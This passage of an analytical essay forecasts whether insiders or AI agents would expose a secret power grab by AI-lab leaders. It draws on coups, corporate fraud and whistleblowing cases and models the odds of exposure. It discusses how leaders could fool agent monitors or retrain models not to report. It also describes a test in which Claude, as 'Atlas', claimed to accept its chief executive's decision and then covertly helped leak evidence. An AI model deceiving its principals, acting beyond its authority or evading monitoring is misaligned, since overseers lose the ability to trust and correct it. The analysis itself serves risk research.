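Political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose work Davidson used to explain how plotters win over commanders, thinks that officers mostly back the side they expect to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews his theory. Singh rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, because both sides belong to the same army and want to rule the country without ruining it, so they rarely fight to the end. He also rejects the idea that officers choose as voters do, by backing the side they prefer. He interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on both sides of several coups, and most said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They had considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both gave them reason to join the side more likely to win.

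In game theory, deciding whether to join a coup is a coordination problem, because each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose an officer loses 100 points if he backs the losing side and nothing if he backs the winner. He believes in the government, so he also gains 10 points for backing it, whoever wins. If he gives the plotters a 60 percent chance, he can expect −40 points from backing them and −50 from backing the government (10 − 60), so he will join a coup that he dislikes. He will join whenever he puts their chance above 55 percent. If his belief in the government were worth 60 points, he would join only above 80 percent, and if it were worth more than 100 points, he would never join.

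In Singh's data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed. On his account, generals can use their connections and control of information to make a coup's outcome look settled, while captains have to persuade or frighten people who outrank them. A president or defence minister should have an even greater advantage, because his orders come down the usual chain of command and each officer expects the next to obey. Yoon, Bolsonaro and the Soviet plotters all failed despite holding high office, but this is weak evidence against Singh because cases known for refused orders will include many failures.

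Moscow in 1991 is one of his main examples. The plotters had far more troops than Yeltsin, but he convinced much of the army that the plotters were weak and losing support. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* describes one way he did this. Yeltsin's men persuaded a major to move six tanks without ammunition close to the parliament. Officers on Yeltsin's side then telephoned friends in the army to say that part of a famous division had changed sides, and the news caused panic in the defence ministry. Aslan's *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (2020) also found significant support for the coordination theory in four Turkish coup attempts outside the chain of command, one of which succeeded.

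Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks he dismisses ideology too easily. The period Singh studies excludes the Kapp Putsch and the 1944 plot against Hitler, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so once the radio announced that he had survived, no claim of wide support could save the coup. In 1936 junior officers seized central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to join them until the emperor, whom hardly any officer would defy, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In both cases officers watched one another, but shared beliefs determined which side they expected to win.

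### Acting from conviction

Xu is the best evidence that some officers act from conviction. He could hardly have refused in order to join the winning side, because in May 1989 he had no reason to think the government would lose, and he told his superiors that they could dismiss him. He may still have hoped that his objection would reach the top and slow things down, as the historian Joseph Torigian suggested to The New York Times.

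Cho's behaviour fits both explanations. He asked Lee to reconsider about a quarter of an hour before the Assembly voted, when Yoon might still have won. Five days later he told prosecutors that he didn't know the law, but had clearly felt it was something he should not do. But he stopped his reinforcements at the bridge only after the vote, when the plan was much less likely to succeed. He may have been acting on the same doubts both times, or he may have stopped the reinforcements because of the vote, and the court may not be able to tell which.

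The Moscow Times does not credit Grachev with democratic convictions, and his contacts with both sides look like the behaviour Singh describes. The motives of Brazil's commanders are less clear. They had legal objections, but each also had reason to doubt that a coup would work without the other. In *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, Lepingwell suggests that the Soviet officers were instead following professional norms, which made them sensitive to threats to the army's independence and the country's unity. Such an officer might tolerate a coup but refuse to shoot civilians for it.

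People usually explain their motives after they know who won. An officer who refused orders may then gain a medal or a ministerial post by claiming that he acted on principle. Singh's Ghanaian officers could have had the opposite incentive, since an officer who had backed several governments in turn was safer saying that he had only protected his men. An officer's actions before the outcome was clear are better evidence of his motives than either explanation.

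Even if most officers follow the side they expect to win, the few who refuse from conviction can change what the others expect, if the others hear about it in time. The Alpha commanders refused together in a gym, where each could see that others were refusing too. Xu refused in a conference room in front of his superiors, then passed the order on to his army by telephone.

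## Which precedents fit an AI lab best

An officer who receives an illegitimate order considers what it is for, whether he believes his superiors' reasons, and who might punish or protect him. The argument for judging an AI lab by coups, leaks and refusals assumes that lab staff would weigh the same things. It has four steps:

1. What insiders do depends on the aim of the scheme, how its leaders justify it and who would oppose it.
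2. An AI lab power grab resembles coups and state secrets in all three respects.
3. Corporate fraud differs from a power grab in all three respects.
4. A forecaster should therefore give the political cases more weight than fraud.

Even if every step is right, exposure could be more or less likely than the fraud figures suggest. The working estimates for large frauds and serious coup plots are both about one in three, so switching from one to the other barely changes the overall chance of exposure. The choice matters more for predicting who would talk, whom they would tell and how late.

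### What a political aim changes

An engineer who wouldn't care about inflated sales figures might be horrified to learn that her employer planned to take over the government. She would also have more to fear from keeping quiet. Some fraud witnesses seem to have talked to limit their own legal liability, and the penalties for helping with a failed coup would be far worse.

But exposing a power grab could also be more dangerous for an employee than reporting a fraud. She may lose her career if the fraud continues, but if the power grab continues, its leaders may soon control the police and could use them against her.

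Suppose she values doing the right thing at 30 points when she reports a fraud and 90 points when she reports a power grab. If the scheme survives her report, she loses 40 points to retaliation for the fraud and 200 for the power grab. On average, she gains from reporting the fraud if its chance of surviving is below 75 percent (30 ÷ 40), and from reporting the power grab if its chance is below 45 percent (90 ÷ 200). With these invented figures, she needs more confidence that her report will work before she reports the power grab, even though she values doing so three times as much. When she is confident, she has much stronger reasons to report the power grab. At a 10 percent chance of survival, reporting it is worth 70 points, compared with 26 for the fraud.

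A political aim therefore makes exposure more likely if insiders trust somebody to act on a report, and less likely otherwise. But it doesn't affect people who don't know about it, and during hidden preparation most of a lab's staff would see at most an odd training run or a rule exempting the chief executive from monitoring. They would probably react as they would to any other suspicious business practice, of which fraud is the best-documented example.

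### A cause can bind or alienate

The German officers who kept quiet about the plot against Hitler show how well shared conviction can protect a secret. But a cause that inspires such loyalty in some people may repel others, and AI labs have given their staff reasons to distrust concentrated power.

In spring 2026, a California jury heard a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that the founders had not wanted better-than-human AI to be "under the control of any one person". He described as "hair-raising" a conversation in which Musk suggested that control of OpenAI might pass to his children. Altman had reason to stress this contrast with his opponent in court, but a lab that recruits people with such a message will employ some who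 joined to prevent one person from controlling AI.

Which of these opposite effects is stronger depends on how freely the leaders can choose their helpers. Leaders who need only twenty people and have hundreds of admirers can pick twenty believers, but if they need particular experts, they may have to rely on people who don't share their views. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have unusual power over their employers because so few people can do the work. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though this is an anecdote and the number had grown by the time he wrote. The scarcity would also disappear if AI systems took over the research, leaving the leaders free to choose helpers for loyalty alone.

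Executives who commit fraud can also appeal to a cause. They may tell staff that the company is changing the world or defending national pride, and some may believe it. Power grabs differ from fraud in how often and how strongly ideology matters, but a forecaster can't assume that every fraud is only about money.

### Who would receive the warning

Someone who betrays a coup plot can turn to the government, but someone who leaks a state secret usually cannot. Grouping coups with state secrets, as the argument does, hides this difference, which matters because lab staff could be in either position. If the lab's leaders are acting alone, an engineer can take her evidence to the government they threaten. If a president or a security agency is part of the scheme, she may be warning the plotters and could be punished for it, like the sailors the Chilean navy prosecuted for trying to expose its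 officers' coup.

When the victim of a plot is powerful, the plotters have reason to tell fewer people, but anyone who does inform can report to someone able to act. Fraud cases provide some evidence that having somewhere useful to report matters, because employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care than elsewhere, and in health care the government is often the victim and pays rewards. A forecaster who wants precedents with a powerful victim can therefore find some among frauds.

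A government could also be divided. If the White House alone were involved, an American engineer might approach Congress, a court or a state attorney general. But she would have to guess which officials the leaders had already won over, and even a modest chance of telling the wrong person could keep her quiet.

### Wirecard and the German regulator

Wirecard, a German payments company that invented much of its business, is evidence against the claim that fraud lacks powerful protectors. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, took action against the journalists who exposed the company.

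Pav Gill became Wirecard's first in-house lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region in September 2017. He told reporters, in a story published in the NZ Herald, that within months two employees accused colleagues of falsifying the accounts. Wirecard's deputy general counsel authorised investigators to copy a finance manager's emails, which contained evidence of fake customers. Jan Marsalek, the executive responsible for the Asian business, then took control of the investigation. In September 2018 the company told Gill to resign with a good reference or be fired.

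Gill took some of the evidence with him as protection and was willing to let the matter drop. But he missed out on jobs because of bad references, and he suspected he was being followed. In October his mother contacted the Financial Times on her own initiative. Gill had not gone to the police because he thought an accusation against a respected company would sound "very fanciful". An engineer who reported a plan to take over the country with AI would probably sound even more fanciful.

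The newspaper published its first story about the Singapore investigation in late January 2019. According to documents seen by Reuters, prosecutors in Munich sent BaFin a sworn statement on Friday 15 February that Wirecard's lawyers had used to support a legal complaint. The following Monday, BaFin banned investors from short selling the company's shares. DW notes that BaFin had never before imposed such a ban for a single company.

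In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists. Almost two months earlier, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt stock exchange had examined more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg News' *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin had access to more trading data, so it may have had other grounds. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, nearly 17 months after the first story, having admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist.

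Mark Branson, who later became head of BaFin, admitted that the newspaper had been right and "ours got it wrong" in an interview with Storbeck and Müller (2025) for *German watchdog says Wirecard mistakes have made it more willing*. They also report that Matthew Earl, a short seller who had co-written a 2016 report on suspicious activity at Wirecard, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff on BaFin's whistleblower hotline had shown no interest in his call.

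Several outside bodies tried to explain the failure. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found a heightened risk that the finance ministry could influence BaFin, because BaFin reported to it so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting. BaFin also lacked information about which shares its own employees held. Opposition parties blamed cronyism, suspicion of foreigners and a longing for a "digital national champion", according to BloombergQuint, though it was an election year and the finance minister was running for chancellor. Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) says the ban made Wirecard's claim that speculators were manipulating its shares more credible. It also mentions questions about Chancellor Angela Merkel's lobbying for the company on a visit to China.

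None of this proves that German officials knew of the fraud, since they may have believed that foreign speculators were attacking a successful German company. A government that counts on a frontier lab to stay ahead of China could protect it in the same way. Officials might suspect that a leaker was working for a rival lab or a foreign state, and investigate her before they investigated the lab.

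Wirecard is only one famous case, and most frauds have no regulator defending them. BaFin also couldn't stop the newspaper from publishing or force prosecutors to pursue its reporters. Leaders who had taken over a state might be able to do both. The case therefore reduces the difference between fraud and a power grab but does not remove it.

### Lab employees as company employees

A frontier lab is a company, and employees who talk could lose mostly the same things as witnesses to a fraud. Many of them hold shares that would lose value if a scandal broke, whereas an army officer who reports a coup plot doesn't usually reduce the value of his savings. In the 2026 trial, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

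Rewards for reporting fraud are large, but they may not match such a stake. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to some 444 whistleblowers since 2012, or about $5 million each on average. An employee could expect such a reward only if the lab's scheme also broke the financial laws that the SEC enforces.

Lab staff also sign confidentiality agreements. In 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce those terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed other labs to propose similar terms. Even an unenforceable agreement can deter someone who can't afford a lawsuit.

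An engineer who disapproves of a project can resign, whereas an officer who objects to an order cannot simply move to another army. The option to resign may reduce the number of people who talk, because engineers can easily avoid taking part and may leave without telling anyone why. Those who leave also lose access to the evidence. But they no longer fear dismissal, and several departures from the same team may alert outsiders.

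Most lab employees do not swear an oath to defend the constitution, as American military officers do. They have no professional tradition of refusing manifestly illegal orders, and no court has told them which orders to refuse. But most of them do not work under the kind of secrecy laws that Ellsberg faced. An ordinary lab engineer who describes what she saw mainly risks her job, her shares and a lawsuit. Secrecy laws may still apply to employees who work on classified contracts, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime.

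Her legal protection is weaker if nobody can say which law the lab has broken. Bullock and Arnold explain that California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of lawbreaking, but the most worrying conduct at a lab may be dangerous without being clearly illegal. An employee who knew that a hidden loyalty was meant for a coup could probably name a crime, but one who knew only that the model favoured the chief executive might not be able to. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would also protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety or national security if they were made to officials or within the company. It would not protect disclosures to the press.

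California passed its own AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the law gives lab staff more protection than before but sets a high threshold for what they may disclose. The article adds that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against whatever an employee reported. The journalist who wrote it covered Snowden's leaks, and he says almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with first tried an official internal channel. Gill's experience at Wirecard shows that this route is dangerous when an executive can take over the investigation.

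All this describes an employee who notices something wrong and wonders whether to report it. It applies less well to someone whom the leaders have told about the power grab and promised a share of the power. That person would care much less about losing equity than about the risk of prison if the scheme failed.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the independent directors, using a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would make the discussions go away if he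 knew about them. Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check some of it with the other people involved.

Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board had no single reason for firing Altman, and cited a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati testified at the same trial that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest.

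By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the three directors still opposing Altman reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and the directors Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

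Money may explain part of this. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had offered to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI but had not yet paid. Its reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats Business Insider's quotation of an unnamed employee, who said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. One anonymous remark can't establish why 747 people signed. Many had worked with Altman for years, and the board had told them very little about its reasons. Sutskever later testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

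Signing the letter also resembled the way officers choose sides in Singh's theory of coups. Once most colleagues had threatened to go, anyone who stayed behind could expect to work for a ruined company, whatever they thought of Altman. The episode does show how much power AI researchers have, as the Brookings article says, but they used that power to restore a leader the board objected to.

The episode did not test how staff would respond to a power grab. Nobody accused Altman of trying to take over a state, and the AI of 2023 could not have helped him do it. The board acted openly and had legal authority to dismiss him. Most employees had no secret to expose and were choosing between a chief executive they knew and directors who had explained little. The 2026 trial did not settle whether the directors were right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with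 OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

An insider took his concerns to the people entitled to remove the leader. They believed him and removed the leader, who was back within a week. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a suspected power grab would need evidence it could show the staff almost immediately.

### Disclosures by lab staff since 2024

Lab employees have disclosed a good deal to the public in other cases. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement. According to the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's wealth. Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI.

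AIWI has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous disclosures to journalists. Of the six, only Kokotajlo worked for a company founded to build advanced AI. The others worked for Facebook, Google, Tesla or Microsoft, and several of their concerns had little to do with frontier models. The anonymous disclosures, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, are closer precedents for an AI lab, since six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, Musk's AI company.

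In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days. That September, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it.

Sixteen cases in a year suggest that shares and confidentiality agreements don't keep lab staff from talking. But AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70 that it reviewed, and it did not ask the companies to corroborate them. It also used only public information, so the collection leaves out concerns that never became public. AIWI finds that every named case led to some change at the company, but people are more likely to remember disclosures that had an effect. For Kokotajlo, it admits that the direct effect on legislation is unknown. Nobody knows how many people were aware of each problem, so we can't calculate a leak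 rate per person from these cases.

None of AIWI's examples involved a plan to seize power. Perhaps the closest was a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract and engineers raised concerns internally. In that case the government wanted more freedom to use the company's AI, and the company's leaders were not trying to take control of the government.

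Employees could also recognise the disclosed conduct without knowing their leaders' intentions. Anyone on a testing team can see that a test lasted days instead of months. But a secret loyalty might be visible only to six people the chief executive had chosen, and they could lose much more than their jobs by talking.

Labs can also use AI to find leakers. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, emails and documents, to identify employees who had seen information that later appeared in the news. The tool did not deter everyone, since an insider told journalists about it. But the FBI left Ellsberg alone for more than a year after learning that he might have copied secret papers, and a lab with such a tool could identify a suspect much sooner.

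### If no past class fits

A sceptic might conclude that no precedent is similar enough. Coup plotters needed soldiers, executives needed accountants, and governments needed translators and technicians, but a lab's leaders might need hardly anyone, and they could use their own AI to watch those few people. The sceptic could also object that the case for political precedents rests on a selection of three features that favour it. Someone else could list pay, contracts, employment law and the right to resign, and conclude that fraud fits better by four features to three.

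Counting similarities is a poor way to choose a class of precedents, because a feature deserves weight only if it changes what insiders do. The evidence for that is uneven. The health-care frauds give some support to the idea that employees are more likely to talk when the victim is powerful and pays rewards. The evidence about ideology consists of individual cases, and nobody has measured the effect of a political aim separately from the other features.

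But a forecaster who rejects every reference class is left with only the inside view, which means imagining how a particular group of engineers would behave. The scheme's unfamiliarity is a good reason to give a wide range, but it doesn't show whether exposure is more or less likely than in the past.

The sceptic is right that human precedents don't apply to work that AI systems have taken over. If AI systems build a secret loyalty into a model, then test and install the model, we can't use the record of human informers to estimate how likely one of those systems is to reveal it. Where people are still involved, they face more familiar choices. An engineer with valuable shares must decide whether to report her employer, or a general whether to join a plot that somebody else may soon betray.

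The political precedents therefore deserve more weight than fraud once the leaders tell helpers what they intend, because the aim and the cause can't affect what the helpers do until then. Before that, fraud is at least as good a guide to an ordinary private lab. If the government has made the work secret, leaks of state secrets are a closer match. The stages overlap, so a forecaster may need more than one row of this table at once.

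| Stage of the attempt | Class that fits best | Why it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preparation in a private lab | Corporate fraud | Staff notice suspicious work without knowing its purpose, and risk their jobs and shares by reporting it | AI may do work that accountants and engineers had to do in past frauds |
| Hidden preparation in a classified project | Leaks of state secrets | Each person sees only part of the work, and disclosure can be a crime | Past leakers mostly exposed government policies, while here the government may be the target |
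| Recruitment of helpers who learn the aim | Betrayed coup plots | Each recruit must join, stay silent or report, and fears that somebody else will talk first | Leaders may need far fewer recruits than coup plotters did |
| Open action that needs soldiers or officials | Refused orders | People must decide quickly whether to obey, and watch what others do | Lab leaders lack a president's or general's authority to give orders |
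| Open action by AI systems alone | None | No person receives an order that he could refuse | Past cases all depended on human cooperation |

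## How fewer people and shorter time change the odds of exposure

The frauds, coups and state secrets that serve as precedents mostly needed dozens or thousands of people, and they lasted months or years. If AI lets a lab's leaders seize power with ten people in three months, fewer insiders will know about the scheme, and each will have less time to expose it.

### Counting person-years

The chance that an insider exposes a scheme in time is roughly:

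chance of exposure before completion = 1 − exp(−NhT)

N is the number of informed people, h is the leak rate per person per year, and T is the number of years until completion, so N times T is the number of person-years. At low leak rates, the results almost match those of the simpler version of Grimes's formula.

The table compares two invented schemes at two leak rates. The 1 percent rate is a deliberately high assumption, and 0.0245 percent is Grimes's highest estimate, which he took from the FBI laboratory scandal.

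| Scheme | Person-years | Exposure at 1% a year | Exposure at 0.0245% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people for three years | 600 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 10 people for three months | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.06% |

The large scheme has 240 times as many person-years as the small one, but the two leak rates differ by a factor of only 41. Even if members of the small scheme are 41 times as likely to talk, it is safer for its leaders, with a 2.5 percent chance of exposure compared with 14 percent for the large one. For the small scheme to have an even chance of exposure, each of its ten members would need a leak rate of about 28 percent a year.

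Involving fewer people and taking less time both lower the odds of exposure. At the 1 percent rate, the chance of exposure is 26 percent for ten people who need the full three years and 39 percent for 200 people who need only three months.

Leaders can also reduce the number of person-years by telling most of their helpers late. If two people prepare for three years and tell 50 others a month before the end, the total is about 10 person-years, and the chance of exposure at the 1 percent rate is about 10 percent. If all 50 knew from the start, the chance would be nearly 80 percent. Machiavelli's advice to tell accomplices at the last minute has the same effect.

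### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to talk. Suppose nine of the ten people have a leak rate of 0.1 percent a year, but the tenth has serious doubts and a rate of 20 percent. The chance of exposure in three months is then about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the doubter. If the leaders notice the doubts and leave that person out, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Leaders can screen ten people this carefully more easily than 200, so a small group may also have a lower leak rate per person.

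The formula also assumes the rate stays constant, but the known warnings of the English, Iranian and Turkish plots came when action was close. Suppose each of ten helpers has a 3 percent chance of reporting the scheme when the leaders explain their aim, however long the scheme lasts. The chance that at least one reports it is then 26 percent. At a steady rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, the same ten people would have a 0.25 percent chance of exposing it in three months. A shorter scheme gives people less time to change their minds, but they still face the shock of learning what they are working on.

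The third assumption is that each person decides independently. But many people may be willing to confirm a colleague's report and yet afraid to make the first one. They can all stay silent for years until a resignation or a news story leads several to talk within days. Mark Klein, the AT&T technician, approached a digital-rights group only after a newspaper had revealed part of the surveillance he knew about.

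This shared fear matters most in large groups. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some early event makes everyone in the scheme willing to talk, each at a rate of 10 percent a year, and a 90 percent chance that nobody ever talks. The average rate is still 1 percent a year, but the large scheme's chance of exposure falls from 99.8 percent to 10 percent, because all 200 people stay silent in nine cases out of ten. The small scheme's chance falls only from 2.5 to 2.2 percent. If fear works like this, the large scheme is about five times as likely to be exposed as the small one, instead of 40 times.

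In the survey of fraud examiners, schemes with several perpetrators typically lasted as long as schemes with one, which suggests that extra participants matter less than the formula implies. Auditors, short sellers and new managers can uncover a scheme without an informer, so limiting how many people know about it does little to stop them, although a shorter scheme gives them less time.

### Whether AI research needs fewer people

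The ten-person scheme is plausible only if AI systems can do work that now takes a large technical staff. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research AI does. The index rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Anthropic's model Claude leads at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. AI at least collaborated closely in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

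Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself warned of the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to look productive. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's claims that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions to its code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since much of it may be routine.

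METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a better check. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is far more than the measured acceleration. One person's output can rise much more than the whole company's speed, so the polls are weak evidence of how many people a project needs.

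METR's findings are hard for outsiders to verify too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

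People still direct the research. METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. Leaders would have to plant a secret loyalty through training, so those who tried in late 2026 would probably still need some skilled people who understood what they were doing.

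But a supervisor is a weaker witness than the engineer who used to do the work, because she may approve a result without reading every file behind it. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for staff to follow. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. Leaders who wanted to misuse the agents would have to fool the monitors, exempt some agents from monitoring or control who read those 50 transcripts. Each option could leave records or require another accomplice, but the leaders might need only a few accomplices.

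Anthropic has described a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder. If the lower, hundredfold figure applied to a power grab, two people could do the work of 200. But the same article reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A lab's leaders could perhaps skip such reviews in a secret project, but they would then be more likely to make mistakes that others noticed.

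### Whether the time is shrinking

If the pace of research determined how long a power grab took, the speedup METR estimated would shorten a three-year scheme to about 19 months. For 200 people at the lower leak rate, the chance of exposure would fall from 14 to 7 percent. Completing the scheme in three months would require work to go 12 times as fast, far beyond that speedup.

Further acceleration is quite possible. METR saw no convincing evidence of a shortage of data or computing power that would slow Anthropic within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test 15 months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)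 evaluated publicly available models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Faster research would not speed up military procurement, however. A lab that relied on hidden loyalties in military systems would have to wait for the armed forces to test, buy and deploy those systems. Its leaders might tell very few people about the scheme during that wait, but auditors and foreign intelligence services would have more time to discover it. Hacking weapons already in service could be much quicker.

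### AI systems as refusers and informants

AI systems that replace human staff may see the same evidence of a power grab that the staff would have seen. The systems could report what they find or refuse to help. Forethought recommends that labs train their research systems to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security. If a system only refused, outsiders would not find out, and the leader could try another model.

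The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that labs give AI systems reporting channels and train the systems to use them. In its main example, an AI agent improving model-training software discovers that an outside account has been given access to unreleased models. The agent traces the change to the employee it is working for and finds that the employee has also switched off security alerts. It reports the evidence through an internal channel without telling the employee.

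The essay argues that such reports will become more useful as AI does more of the research, because human staff may no longer know the details well enough to recognise misconduct. An AI system also has no career to lose. The essay leaves open whether an AI should refuse a harmful instruction or carry it out and report it afterwards. In a power grab, refusing would warn the leader, but complying would help to build the secret loyalty, and the report might achieve nothing if nobody acted on it.

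An AI system has already done something similar in a test. In a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in a fictional version of the company. They gave it access to staff messages, calendars and research files, and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting safety results for a model the company was about to release and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed.

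Atlas replied that it respected his decision, then continued to act on the problem without telling him. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes how Atlas tried to contact outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to raise the matter outside the company and helped her leak it. Like Colonel Cho in Seoul, Atlas didn't openly defy its superior, but it went further than Cho by getting the information out.

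The study shows that such behaviour is possible, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often it would happen. The researchers built the situation to see what Claude would do if its employer seemed to be hiding a danger, and their instructions encouraged it to act on its conscience. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to present AI as dangerous. The hidden problem was a failed safety test, so the study gives no direct evidence about a power grab.

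Even if AI systems were willing to report, false alarms could make their reports useless. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If agents wrongly reported misconduct once in every million decisions, they would send at least 1,000 false reports a month, several times the number of cases that human reviewers now receive. In the essay's example of a false alarm, an agent sees that someone has removed three cases from a safety test and suspects sabotage, then learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the removed cases. A plotter could also fabricate evidence against a colleague, or flood the reporting channel with false reports to hide a true one.

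The leaders could also train a model not to blow the whistle. Aengus Lynch, who led the simulation study, called whistleblowing "AI out of control" even if Claude's motives were ethical, and Anthropic's post called it misaligned behaviour that needed mitigation. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes a system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that also calls it unintended. A chief executive planning a power grab could therefore order staff to remove it as routine safety work, without revealing why. This would probably be easier than making human staff loyal, because the leaders could test copies of a model on the same request thousands of times and retrain it until it complied.

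For the same reason, the formula can't treat 30,000 agents as 30,000 informed people. Copies of one model are likely to react to the same evidence in similar ways, so if one stays silent, most of the others probably will too. A forecaster could instead estimate one chance that the AI systems as a group get a usable warning to an outsider. If this chance is 20 percent, and the ten people in the small scheme have a 2.5 percent chance of exposing it, the combined chance is about 22 percent:

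1 − (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.22

The 20 percent figure is invented, and no existing study supports a particular value. But the calculation shows that in a very small scheme, the AI systems' behaviour could matter much more than the people's consciences. Both sides would therefore have reason to control the reporting channel, and the essay acknowledges that a company could secretly sabotage an internal channel. It also predicts that companies will have little incentive to adopt AI whistleblowing unless regulation requires it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no leader could single-handedly remove government oversight.

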